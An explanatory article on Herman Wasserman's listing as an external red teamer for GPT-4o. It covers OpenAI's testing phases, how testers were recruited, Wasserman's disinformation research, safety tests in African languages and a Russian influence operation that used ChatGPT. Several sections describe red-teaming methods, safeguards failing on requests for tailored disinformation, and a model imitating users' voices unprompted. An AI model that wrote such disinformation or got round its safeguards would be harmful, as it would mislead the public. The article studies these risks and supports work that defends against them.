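# Herman Wasserman's role as an external red teamer for OpenAI's GPT-4o

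## What the published record says about Wasserman's role

Herman Wasserman is a South African scholar of journalism and disinformation, and one of the outside experts who tested OpenAI's model GPT-4o for faults and dangers in 2024. The only direct evidence of his role is his name in a list headed "Red Teamers" in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The list appears near the end of the version that OpenAI posted to the preprint server arXiv in October 2024, and also in the PDF on its own site, dated 8 August 2024. The web-page edition credits only OpenAI's own contributors.

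A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Red teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer learns of its faults. An external red teamer is a tester from outside the company. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model accepts text, audio, images and video, and handles them all with a single neural network, whereas OpenAI's earlier voice feature used three separate models in sequence.

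Wasserman is professor of journalism at Stellenbosch University, where he chairs the journalism department and directs the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa. According to the Social Science Research Council's contributor profile, *Herman Wasserman*, he worked as a newspaper journalist before he became an academic, and he edits the journal *African Journalism Studies*. He is an elected member of the Academy of Science of South Africa. In the Centre's newsletter, *Under the Influence*, he announces a three-year Canadian grant to bring together organisations that work against disinformation.

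Wasserman may have become director after the testing. Stellenbosch University still called the Centre "newly established" in a March 2025 news item, *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025* (2025), more than eight months after the GPT-4o testing period closed. His publications are a safer guide to what OpenAI could have known about him in early 2024.

### Whether the name is his

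OpenAI listed the testers' names without affiliations, countries or subjects, so the entry alone does not prove that this Herman Wasserman is the Stellenbosch professor.

The best evidence that the Herman Wasserman on OpenAI's list is the disinformation scholar is that the list also names Dani Madrid-Morales. The two men edited *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022) together, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment's profile *Herman Wasserman*. A list of about a hundred people could include one namesake by chance, but it is very unlikely to include namesakes of both editors, especially since OpenAI gives "mis/disinformation" among the testers' fields of expertise. The identification is an inference, but there is little reason to doubt it.

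There is no direct confirmation that this Wasserman was OpenAI's red teamer. The Social Science Research Council's profile covers his visiting professorships, prizes, editorships and books but doesn't mention OpenAI. Neither does the university's account of his March 2025 talk, although the talk was about deepfakes, chatbots and disinformation. Wasserman appears to have published no account of the work, and OpenAI no explanation of why it chose him. These omissions are weak evidence against the identification, since academic profiles record posts and honours and could easily leave out a spell of testing for a company. According to Stellenbosch University's *Coordinating Team*, he also works as an independent consultant, as director of the Institute for Media Analysis in South Africa. He could have got the testing work that way, but no document connects the two.

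### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o, who between them spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. From early March to late June 2024, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training and with different safeguards. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new kinds of risk, and try to get past safeguards that were still in development. It wanted them to pay particular attention to the risks of speech input and output.

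The work ran in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version under test | Model took in | Model produced | Form of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One prompt, one reply |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and extended exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Extended exchanges |
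| 4 | 65 | Final release candidates, compared with one another | Audio, video | Audio | Extended exchanges in real time |

The testers used an internal OpenAI tool in the first three phases. In the fourth, they spoke to the model through the iPhone app's voice mode, as a customer would, and used the internal tool to review and tag the results.

The phase greatly affected what a disinformation specialist could test. A tester in phase 1 could check whether the model would voice a false claim on request, but could not use several turns to overcome a refusal. The model returned images only in phase 3, so a tester could request a misleading picture only then. Phase 4 came closest to ordinary use, and the model answered only in speech. The model took in and produced audio in all four phases, so whichever phase Wasserman joined, he was testing a system that could talk, unlike the text-producing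 version that the public received first.

The testers covered a wide range of risks. Some were familiar from text models: violent or illegal sexual content, self-harm, bias, private information, copyright, and misinformation and disinformation. (Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive; misinformation is false content spread without that intent.) Others mattered more once the model could hear and see:

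- identifying a person, or working out a location
- fraud and impersonation
- "ungrounded inference", meaning a guess about a speaker that the audio cannot support, such as how intelligent the speaker is
- "sensitive trait attribution", meaning a judgement that the audio might support, such as the speaker's accent or nationality
- the model's reading of emotions, and users' tendency to treat it as human

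OpenAI also had testers probe the model's abilities in natural science and record how it behaved in different languages.

The testers described their own expertise, and OpenAI lists 26 fields without matching them to names. Journalism and media studies are not on the list. The fields closest to Wasserman's published work are "Mis/disinformation" and "Political Use", so he may well have named one or both, but this is a guess based on his career.

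Besides exposing faults, the testers' material gave OpenAI the basis for several quantitative evaluations. In these, human or automated graders scored the model's answers against set criteria, such as whether it had refused a request. In some cases OpenAI used the testers' insights to generate synthetic data, and it sometimes reused their examples to check whether a safeguard worked across many voices. One person's prompts could therefore have had a lasting effect on the tests without any public record of who wrote them.

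### Release before the end of testing

OpenAI released the model before the red teaming was finished. On 13 May it opened text and image input and text output to the public, and said in its launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), that "extended red team access" would start the same day. Testing continued for about six more weeks. According to the system card, two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's autonomous capabilities only after the text release. External red teaming of the API, the interface through which developers build on the model, was still under way when the card appeared in August.

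This sequence makes some sense because the red teaming focused mainly on audio, and OpenAI held back audio output in May. OpenAI also reported that its evaluations of text and vision had found no risks beyond those already described for earlier models. Still, a tester who started in June could have influenced the voice product and later updates, but not the decision to release the text version in May.

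### What the numbers allow

The four phases add up to 170 places, but many testers almost certainly worked in more than one phase. The published list has only 97 individual names, and OpenAI would hardly have described 170 people as "more than 100". With a pool of about 100, the average tester would have filled 1.7 places.

The list also has only 97 names, one of them given as "Alexa W", so if OpenAI had at least 101 individual testers, at least four are missing. OpenAI does not explain the gap. It lists three organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI) under a separate heading, and under another it names ten people who worked on Uhura, a set of evaluations in African languages. Wasserman is not among those ten, and his scholarship on African media is no reason to credit him with that work.

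Phases 1 and 2 had 40 places between them, so at most 40 of the 101 testers worked in either. If everyone in the pool took part in at least one of the four phases, at least 61 worked only in phase 3, phase 4 or both. A tester picked at random therefore has at least a 60% chance of having worked only in the later phases. This is weak evidence of when Wasserman took part, since OpenAI may have brought in specialists on some subjects early and others late.

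In its launch announcement on 13 May, OpenAI counted more than 70 external experts, in fields including misinformation. The first two phases were too small to include that many, so the third had presumably begun by then, assuming the May and August counts cover the same exercise. The rise from "70+" in May to "more than 100" in August suggests that some thirty people joined after the launch. Wasserman could have been in either group.

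The public documents do not show which phase or phases he worked in, what OpenAI asked him to test, whether he tested the model in English or another language, how many hours he spent or whether he was paid. The figure of 29 countries comes without a breakdown, so it is not certain that South Africa is one of them. It is also unknown whether he belonged to the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, the pool of outside experts for which the company opened applications in 2023, because OpenAI does not mark the network's members on the list.

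The published record also doesn't identify any findings Wasserman may have reported. OpenAI attributes the testers' results on misinformation to "red teamers" collectively. It quotes one tester directly, on the model's grasp of research-level quantum physics, without naming them. The lack of a finding under Wasserman's name is therefore not evidence of how much he contributed. It would also be wrong to credit him with the group's findings on misinformation just because he studies the subject.

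### The statement on endorsement

Directly above the names, OpenAI thanks its testers for helping at early stages of development and for informing its risk assessments and the card. It adds that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". This is standard wording, which OpenAI repeated word for word on the contributors' page for o1, a later model, so it is no sign that Wasserman or anyone else on the GPT-4o list had raised an objection.

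Given this statement, Wasserman's name on the list is not evidence that he thought GPT-4o safe, agreed with the release in May, or approved of OpenAI's rules on political content, though he may have held any of those views privately. The card also gives the testers no formal say over release. In that connection it names OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the evaluations that the company ran under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for rating severe risks before a release. The testers supplied evidence, but the documents do not show how much weight OpenAI gave to any one person's evidence.

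## Why OpenAI recruited experts by region and subject

OpenAI appears to have given no public reason for choosing Wasserman, and its published criteria for testers do not mention media scholars or the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia). Any explanation must therefore be inferred from what the company has written about recruiting testers in general. His career fits that reasoning well, but so would the careers of many other scholars, so the fit does not show why OpenAI picked him in particular.

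### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI had already used disinformation specialists to test GPT-4, an earlier model. It began recruiting outside experts for that work in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. The system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists their main fields, including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and "dis/misinformation".

The group was much narrower by region. OpenAI wrote that the group's members "typically have ties to English-speaking, Western countries", and gave the US, Canada and the UK as examples. It thought this selection had probably influenced how members interpreted particular risks and probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. OpenAI was acknowledging a limitation in its selection rather than reporting a test result, and it gave no example there of a risk the group had missed.

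OpenAI also admitted a bias towards people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and towards the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. As a professor at Stellenbosch, Wasserman could help with the geographic bias, but he could do little about the academic one because he had the same kind of background as the people OpenAI had already been recruiting.

### The call for a Red Teaming Network

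Later in 2023, OpenAI invited experts from around the world to apply to its Red Teaming Network. Until then it had mostly picked testers afresh before each major launch. It now wanted a standing pool of testers it could call on at different stages of a model's development. It wrote that it was "prioritizing geographic as well as domain diversity".

OpenAI required applicants to have proven expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for fluency in more than one language, and for people from underrepresented groups and many regions. It did not require technical ability or earlier experience with AI, so scholars of journalism could qualify.

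OpenAI told applicants that as little as five hours a year would still be valuable, and that it would not call every member for every model. It paid members for their time on projects. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which barred them from revealing specified information, and a project could stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research. If Wasserman worked on similar terms, they would be enough to explain why he has published nothing about the testing. Any one person on the list may also have contributed only a few hours.

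Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI aimed to notify applicants by the end of the year. Testing of GPT-4o began about two months later. Wasserman could have just joined the network by then, but there is no record that he did.

In the call, OpenAI named 26 fields of interest, including "Mis/disinformation", "Political Use", "Persuasion" and "Languages and Linguistics". The GPT-4o system card lists the same 26 fields, in the same order, as the testers' "self-reported" expertise. A hundred people describing themselves freely would hardly have produced that list, so most likely they chose from a menu on a form, or OpenAI copied its old list into the card. Either would explain why the card omits journalism and media studies, which were also missing from the call. Their absence is therefore no sign that OpenAI had no media scholars among its testers.

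The match also suggests that OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o through the network, or at least with its application form. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI found any one tester, because the company could have given the same form to people it approached directly.

The priority for geography looks like a response to the Western bias in the GPT-4 group, though the call did not mention that bias. OpenAI later counted 29 countries for GPT-4o, based on the testers' "geographic backgrounds". That phrase could cover a tester who was born in Nairobi but has lived in California for twenty years, and who may know little about the last Kenyan election. Wasserman, by contrast, lives and works in the region he studies.

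### How OpenAI matches testers to risks

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give the fullest account of the company's reasoning. They name four purposes of outside testing:

- finding new risks, as when GPT-4o's testers discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted
- finding ways around safeguards
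- adding specialist knowledge to the assessment of risks
- obtaining an independent view, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest

Ahmad and her co-authors count "knowledge of regional politics" and cultural context as specialist knowledge, alongside technical fields such as law and medicine. This argument differs from the one in the call, where geography was a matter of diversity. Any capable South African would add diversity, but to judge whether a false claim about a South African election would be believed, and by whom, OpenAI needs someone who has studied such claims. Wasserman would qualify on both counts.

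OpenAI's staff begin with "threat modelling", which means working out who might use the system to harm whom, and how. They consider what they expect the model to be newly good at, where earlier models broke the rules, and how people are likely to use it. The resulting priorities determine the mix of testers, who may differ in profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more. GPT-4o could produce both speech and images, so a larger role for disinformation specialists would have made sense, although Ahmad and her co-authors do not describe how OpenAI chose the GPT-4o group.

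OpenAI's staff decide which subjects and regions matter before they recruit outside testers. The testers can then widen those priorities, but if nobody at OpenAI has thought of a danger, the company may never recruit the person who would recognise it.

Ahmad and her co-authors also list questions that testers might start from. On politics and elections, they ask how a model might help someone write campaign material, target voters, or analyse and forecast public opinion. They also ask whether a model has become more persuasive on sensitive topics, and whether its answers on controversial subjects leave out valid points of view. These questions are close to Wasserman's interests, whether or not OpenAI put them to him.

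A tester usually submits the prompt, the model's reply, a category, a risk rating, and notes explaining the rating. Regional knowledge probably matters most in the notes, where the tester can explain why a reply that looks harmless to a reader in San Francisco may repeat a slur or a rumour that has already led to violence elsewhere. OpenAI then decides whether the reply breaks one of its policies and, if none applies, whether it needs a new one.

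The paper dates from November 2024, about five months after the GPT-4o testing ended, so it describes OpenAI's general practice rather than the specific choices made that spring. In the accompanying blog post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI again gave "regional political knowledge, or languages spoken" as examples of what it looks for in testers.

### What Wasserman's research could add

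Wasserman has argued for years that scholars study false information mostly in the US and Europe, and that the resulting remedies are too narrow for other places. He has tried to fill this gap in much of his own work, often with Madrid-Morales. None of the three studies below tested an AI model, but they are useful to a tester because they help show which false claims people believe and pass on, and why.

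In 2018 the two men ran an online survey in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, using questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans in 2016. They published early results from 755 people in The Conversation, in *Study sheds light on scourge of fake news in Africa*. In the survey, 38% of Kenyans, 35% of South Africans and 28% of Nigerians had shared a story that turned out to be made up, compared with 16% of Americans. About a quarter of Kenyans and Nigerians, and a fifth of South Africans, admitted to sharing stories they knew were false.

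In the version published in 2019, these last figures changed to 29% for Kenya, 25% for South Africa and 18% for Nigeria. Nigeria, which had been level with Kenya, fell to last place, so the early ranking of the three countries is not very reliable. The gap with the US on stories that turned out to be made up is wide, but the surveys were from different years, and the African respondents were probably more urban and better off than their countries' populations as a whole.

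The surveys could not show why people shared such stories, so for *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* (2021), Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They showed the students two real hoaxes, about plastic rice from China and radiation from mobile phones, and then a false political story from each group's own country.

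Many students said they would pass on the health and food stories out of civic duty, in case they were true. One Zambian argued that stopping to verify the rice story could lead to deaths, whereas sharing it would harm no one. Far fewer students would have shared the political story, and some of them saw it as a joke mocking a politician. Research in Denmark and the US had traced the sharing of hostile political rumours to a "need for chaos", a wish to bring down the whole political system. The African focus groups showed no sign of that motive. The students were volunteers, mostly from the social sciences, so they were not representative of the general public.

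A tester who knew these focus group results might ask a chatbot for a food scare worded as a warning to relatives on WhatsApp, or for a political falsehood presented as satire, as well as for the more obvious fake news article about a politician. A model trained to refuse the fake article might well write the other two.

Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Ahmed (2024) studied foreign influence in *The geopolitics of disinformation*. In late 2022 they surveyed 4,613 people online in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia. Respondents rated four statements on a scale from 1 ("definitely not true") to 4 ("definitely true"). Russia's government favoured two of them, one blaming NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine and the other blaming Western sanctions for the food and energy crises. China's government favoured the other two, one blaming foreign forces for the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and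 the other blaming the US for any future war over Taiwan.

The researchers had expected people who followed Chinese or Russian news outlets to believe these statements more, but they found no consistent link. People's views of the great powers were a better predictor. Respondents with a favourable view of the US were less likely to believe each of the four statements. The association was strongest for the statement about Taiwan, with a regression coefficient of −0.65, against −0.14 to −0.32 for the other three. Because the survey took place only once, it cannot establish whether the view of the US or the belief came first. The sample was also younger, more urban and better educated than the four populations.

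The researchers' summary for Asia Times, which said that most people believed the narratives, is a little too broad. On the Taiwan statement, the South African average was 2.47, just under the midpoint of the scale, and the averages in Angola and Zambia were lower. South Africans were much more willing to blame sanctions for the food and energy crises, with an average of 3.07.

The survey also points to a difficulty in testing chatbots on disinformation. The statement about NATO is a disputed interpretation of a war, which some people hold sincerely and some governments promote for their own ends. A model that refused to discuss it would be useless to a South African student, but presenting it as settled fact would help a government promote it. A tester who knows how such claims circulate in the region can better judge where an answer goes wrong.

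In *Disinformation in Africa*, a 2024 magazine article by Derome, Wasserman traces part of the problem to the colonial period, when the authorities tightly controlled journalism and people turned to rumour, songs and satire instead. He told Derome that many Africans still distrust even independent media. He added that the recurring themes of disinformation are rooted in local social issues, and that governments often use laws against "fake news" to silence critics. This last point matters for a company that writes rules on false content, because what a government calls disinformation may be accurate reporting.

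He has said much less publicly about AI than about disinformation. In early 2023, a year before the GPT-4o testing began, he introduced a seminar on ChatGPT at Stellenbosch. *ChatGPT under the spotlight at SU seminar* (Booyens, 2023) reports that he warned journalism students they might soon have to deal with press releases "churned out by a chatbot". He closed by calling for people to learn to use and create media critically and responsibly. OpenAI could have learned from this that he was interested in chatbots, but not that he had any experience testing them, which its call did not require.

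Wasserman gave a talk on deepfakes and chatbots in March 2025, after the testing. According to Stellenbosch University, he proposed regulation, investigative journalism, media literacy and academic research as answers to disinformation. All four address the society around a chatbot. The university's short account does not cover whether he thinks developers can make the models themselves safer through outside testing.

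### OpenAI's outside testing since 2024

A year after the paper on red teaming, OpenAI's public account of outside testing had a different emphasis. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described three forms of third-party assessment. Independent organisations run their own evaluations of a model. Outside reviewers check OpenAI's methods where a test would be too expensive for anyone else to repeat. Subject experts try a model on tasks from their field and complete surveys on how much it helped.

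OpenAI's examples come from biology, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself, and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts devised biological scenarios and judged how much the model could help a novice carry them out. OpenAI does not mention disinformation in the post or give region or language as a reason for choosing anyone.

OpenAI may still recruit people like Wasserman. It treats red teaming as a separate activity and wrote that "structured red teaming efforts" continue, but it gave no details of who takes part in them.

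The post includes more detail about contracts than the 2023 call. Assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. It offers them payment that does not depend on the results. In one contract excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. These terms apply to third-party assessors, and OpenAI has not published the contracts that the GPT-4o red teamers signed.

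OpenAI named several organisations in the post, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, but no individual experts. It promised to keep supporting assessors who publish their work, but did not commit to crediting individual testers by name, the way it had credited Wasserman in 2024.

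## What tests and later misuse show about regional expertise

Testers who speak many languages have found faults in GPT-4o that OpenAI's automated tests were poorly suited to finding. The evidence that knowing a region's politics also helps is weaker. OpenAI has not published a comparison between testers who know a region and testers who don't, working on the same model, which would settle the question.

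### What GPT-4o's testers found

The testers got GPT-4o to repeat false statements aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew that its text models could do this, but the testers worried that a falsehood might be more persuasive or harmful when spoken, especially if the user told the model to sound emotive or emphatic. OpenAI listed this among the problems for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development".

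Testers also heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent, which OpenAI saw as a possible sign of bias towards certain accents and languages. OpenAI's automated tests would probably have missed the problem, because they nearly always scored a written transcript of the model's speech, which doesn't record accent. Someone who knows Swahili has to listen to the model to notice that it speaks Swahili with a foreign accent. OpenAI ran a separate test on accents, but only on those of users. It played the model 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found that the model's answers were only marginally worse.

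The testers' recordings also showed that one of the safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. OpenAI had built a filter to cut GPT-4o off when it strayed from its approved voices, because the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. In the results OpenAI published in August 2024, the filter caught every meaningful deviation, in English and in other languages, but it still interrupted too many harmless conversations outside English.

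A single recording can prove that a fault exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. Testers choose prompts to make the model fail, and GPT-4o's testers worked on versions that kept changing. If they had logged fifty spoken conspiracy theories, the number would mostly reflect how hard they had tried to elicit them. Estimating how often the fault occurs requires a fixed set of questions and consistent scoring.

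Senekal and Brokensha (2023), two scholars at the University of the Free State in South Africa, had done this on a small scale with an earlier version of ChatGPT. They picked ten conspiracy theories that came from South Africa or were relevant to it, such as the claims that the apartheid government created HIV and that Nelson Mandela died in 1985. They asked ChatGPT about each one twice, and each of them scored every answer for truthfulness from 1 to 4. The average was 3.73, and 32 of the 40 scores were 4s.

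ChatGPT's one clear failure was about Hamilton Naki, a laboratory assistant to the surgeon Christiaan Barnard. It wrote that Naki had prepared the donor heart for the first human heart transplant, in 1967, but Naki took no part in the operation. The New York Times, the British Medical Journal and The Lancet all printed versions of this story in 2005 and later corrected them. A tester who checked the answer against the original articles would have passed it. Even the two South African scholars disagreed about how serious the error was, and each of the two Naki answers got a low score from only one of them.

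Local knowledge revealed an error on one of the ten topics and gave some reassurance about the other nine. But Senekal and Brokensha asked the model whether the theories were true. A propagandist would ask it to write an article promoting one, which a model can do even if it answers the question correctly.

### Persuasion tests in the United States

OpenAI responded to the testers' worry about spoken falsehoods by citing its own persuasion study. For the voice part, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. It compared how far GPT-4o and human speakers shifted people's hypothetical party preferences, using both recorded clips and live conversations.

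| Format | Speaker | Immediate effect | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip | Human | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation | Human | 8.85% | 1.78% |

The AI clips had 78% of the human clips' immediate effect on opinions, and the AI conversations had 65% of the human conversations' effect. Very little of either effect remained a week later. Under the rules it used at the time, OpenAI rated the voice as low risk and text at the bottom of "medium". Overall, AI-written articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional writers' work, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, on topics such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage.

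These results are weak evidence about African audiences. Every participant in the voice study lived in the US, and the strength of Americans' party loyalty is a poor guide to whether someone in Lusaka would believe a voice message about poisoned food. The study measured party preference rather than belief in a false claim, and OpenAI reported no separate test of emotive speech, so the testers' worry was not addressed even for Americans. An effect 78% as large as a human's is also not obviously reassuring, since a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once for very little money.

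### Tests in African languages

The Uhura tests come closer to African users. OpenAI and outside researchers had two English tests translated into five African languages. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. OpenAI reported these percentages of correct answers:

| Language | Science: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Science: GPT-4 | Science: GPT-4o | Truthfulness: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Truthfulness: GPT-4 | Truthfulness: GPT-4o |
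|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 89.7 | 94.8 | 53.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 27.4 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 42.6 | 55.4 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 28.8 | 75.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 59.2 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 62.0 | 64.4 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 31.7 | 65.8 | 28.3 | 41.3 | 51.1 |

In the text of the system card, OpenAI wrote that science accuracy in Hausa rose from 6.1% to 71.4%. In the table, those figures are for Amharic, and the Hausa score rose from 26.1% to 75.4%. The table is almost certainly right, because OpenAI also gave the earlier gap between English and Hausa as about 54 points, which fits a Hausa score of 26.1%, not 6.1%.

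GPT-4o did far better than its predecessors on science. In most of these languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had done little better than guessing, which would give about 25%. GPT-4o improved less on truthfulness. According to OpenAI's table, the truthfulness gap with English grew between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from 25.3 to 30.3 points in Yoruba and from 13.6 to 17.0 in Swahili, because the English score rose faster. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that the gap had narrowed in every language on both tests.

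*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) is the fuller study that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI paid for the development of the datasets, and three of its staff were co-authors. The study added Zulu and tested models from several companies. GPT-4o averaged 58.1% on truthfulness across the six African languages, against 80.4% in English. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's newer o1-preview had narrowed the gap, scoring 69.3% against 82.5%.

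Bayes and colleagues recruited professional translators through Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages, and a coordinator for each language reviewed the results. Translators could flag questions that made no sense locally, but the questions came from English tests that lean heavily towards American and European topics. A model could therefore score full marks in Zulu without being tested on a rumour that circulates in KwaZulu-Natal.

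OpenAI also reported results from a reading test that its partners wrote from scratch with fluent speakers. GPT-4o scored 44.2% on it in Amharic, compared with GPT-4's 41.6%, although it had improved by 44 points on the translated science questions. The reading test had 77 Amharic questions and measured a different skill, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the translated science test would have overestimated the model's Amharic.

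In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write disinformation, which none of the tests above did. They used 324 false narratives and 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political orientation. The models produced about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi.

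The models' safeguards often failed on more than 60% of the requests for tailored text, and on more than 85% for Grok and GPT. In every model except Llama, safeguards failed more often, by up to 10 percentage points, when the researchers asked for a version aimed at a particular kind of reader. Every model except Mistral refused requests aimed at Russian readers more often than those aimed at other readers, so testing only requests aimed at American readers would have given a misleading picture of how well the safeguards worked.

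Leite and colleagues included no African language, so their percentages can't be applied to Hausa or Zulu. They also found that the models adapted a false story to a country more easily than to a generation. If that holds more widely, a propagandist no longer needs to know a country well to write something that looks local. A specialist's judgement would still be useful in assessing whether local readers would be taken in.

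### A fake expert in South African newspapers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real operation of this kind that the company named "No Bell". Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia. The user generated articles and social media posts about African politics, mostly by prompting in English, and sometimes pasted in Russian instructions that supposedly came from a manager. The operation's name refers to an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

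Some of the posts went to Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. According to ADF Magazine, Meta shut down 37 accounts and 29 pages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Russian network that used AI-generated content "posing as grassroots news" in sub-Saharan Africa. The pages had little reach. One had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

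The operation did better with established news sites, which ran many of its long articles under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin". His biography said he had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but the university's library had no record of him. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he existed. It did not say that ChatGPT had written all 53, or which model the user had worked with, so the case can't show that GPT-4o's testers missed something.

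Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, confirmed 42 of the articles, according to Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026). At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them a total of 77 times, including 45 times on platforms associated with Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group. ADF Magazine reports 38 articles and 73 publications for the same investigation. Vanguard, a Nigerian media group, had itself run Godsin's articles and removed them after Code for Africa contacted it.

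One of the articles claimed that the US was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town, after cutting aid to the rest of South Africa. Independent Media's Sunday Independent published it on 25 September 2025 and fully retracted it eight days later. By then, Microsoft's news portal MSN had carried the story, and a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had made a video about it.

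Before release, testers could have found that a model would write such articles on request. A tester who knew South African politics might well have thought of Orania, a subject on which a false story was likely to spread. It is less clear what OpenAI should have done with the finding, since an honest columnist may also want an article that criticises Western policy in Africa or praises Angola's president. The clearest deception was the invented author, and the model could not check who would sign the article.

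Language tests would not have helped much either. The user worked mainly in English, the models' strongest language. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes an earlier case in which accounts also generated English articles and comments, supporting one candidate in Ghana's 2024 presidential election. OpenAI found another operation producing French articles that praised Russia's role in Africa. The low scores in Amharic and Yoruba matter more to people who ask a chatbot for facts in those languages than to propagandists who write for English-language newspapers.

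Editors could have stopped Godsin by emailing the University of Oslo about his supposed master's degree. When Code for Africa asked, the university replied that it offered no such programme and had no record of such a student. The South African, another news site, had published one of his articles as partner content under the name of its campaign manager. It later removed the piece and promised tighter control over paid material.

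The method is also older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, an August 2026 study with Code for Africa, identifies 44 ghost reporters and fake experts who had promoted Russian interests in African media since 2021. Their articles or quotes appeared on 138 websites. OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not seem to determine an operation's reach, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it probably mattered more. AI may still make such work easier. Sbu Ngalwa, secretary-general of The African Editors Forum, told Vanguard that it "lowers the barrier of entry for disinformation" at a time when newsrooms are smaller and under more pressure.

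Regional knowledge could have been most useful for predicting where the articles would appear. In May 2024, while GPT-4o was still being tested, Daily Maverick (2024) reported that South African researchers had identified three X accounts that appeared to connect a Russian online community with South African political debate. One belonged to IOL, Independent Media's news site, which later published Godsin. A tester who followed that research could have warned OpenAI about this route, though the warning would have helped the staff who investigate misuse after release more than those who train the model to refuse.

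## Criticisms of external red teaming and the replies

Nobody appears to have published a criticism or a defence of Wasserman's part in testing GPT-4o. The debate is about external red teaming in general, and much of the testimony comes from people who tested an earlier model, GPT-4.

### Secrecy

Testers who sign an NDA can't speak freely about what they found. For *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models, two of whom asked to stay anonymous because of their NDAs. One tester said they had worked on five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months, with specific functions to test on each. Most of the testers said that OpenAI had listened and made changes. Little of this would help someone misuse a model, so the NDAs seem to discourage testers from discussing harmless details as well as dangerous ones.

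Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared the public information on six red-teaming exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the hacking conference DEF CON. They found specific examples of harmful output for only three, including one for which Anthropic had released all 38,961 attacks. The developers followed no common standard for what to report, and none gave the complete cost.

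OpenAI replies that it does publish findings in its system cards, but that some details are too dangerous to release. For example, Ahmad and colleagues say that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, could help people misuse the model if it became widely known.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a chemical recipe. It is a weaker reason for secrecy in Wasserman's field, because propagandists already know that a chatbot can write a false news story, and it does not justify withholding which countries the testers came from. Feffer and colleagues asked developers to name the significant risks they had knowingly left untested and to publish their costs. Neither disclosure would help an attacker much.

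By the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI was also giving less detail about bad behaviour, according to Sherwood News. In the GPT-4 card, it had printed some of the testers' prompts with the answers of both the early and the final model, including instructions for laundering money.

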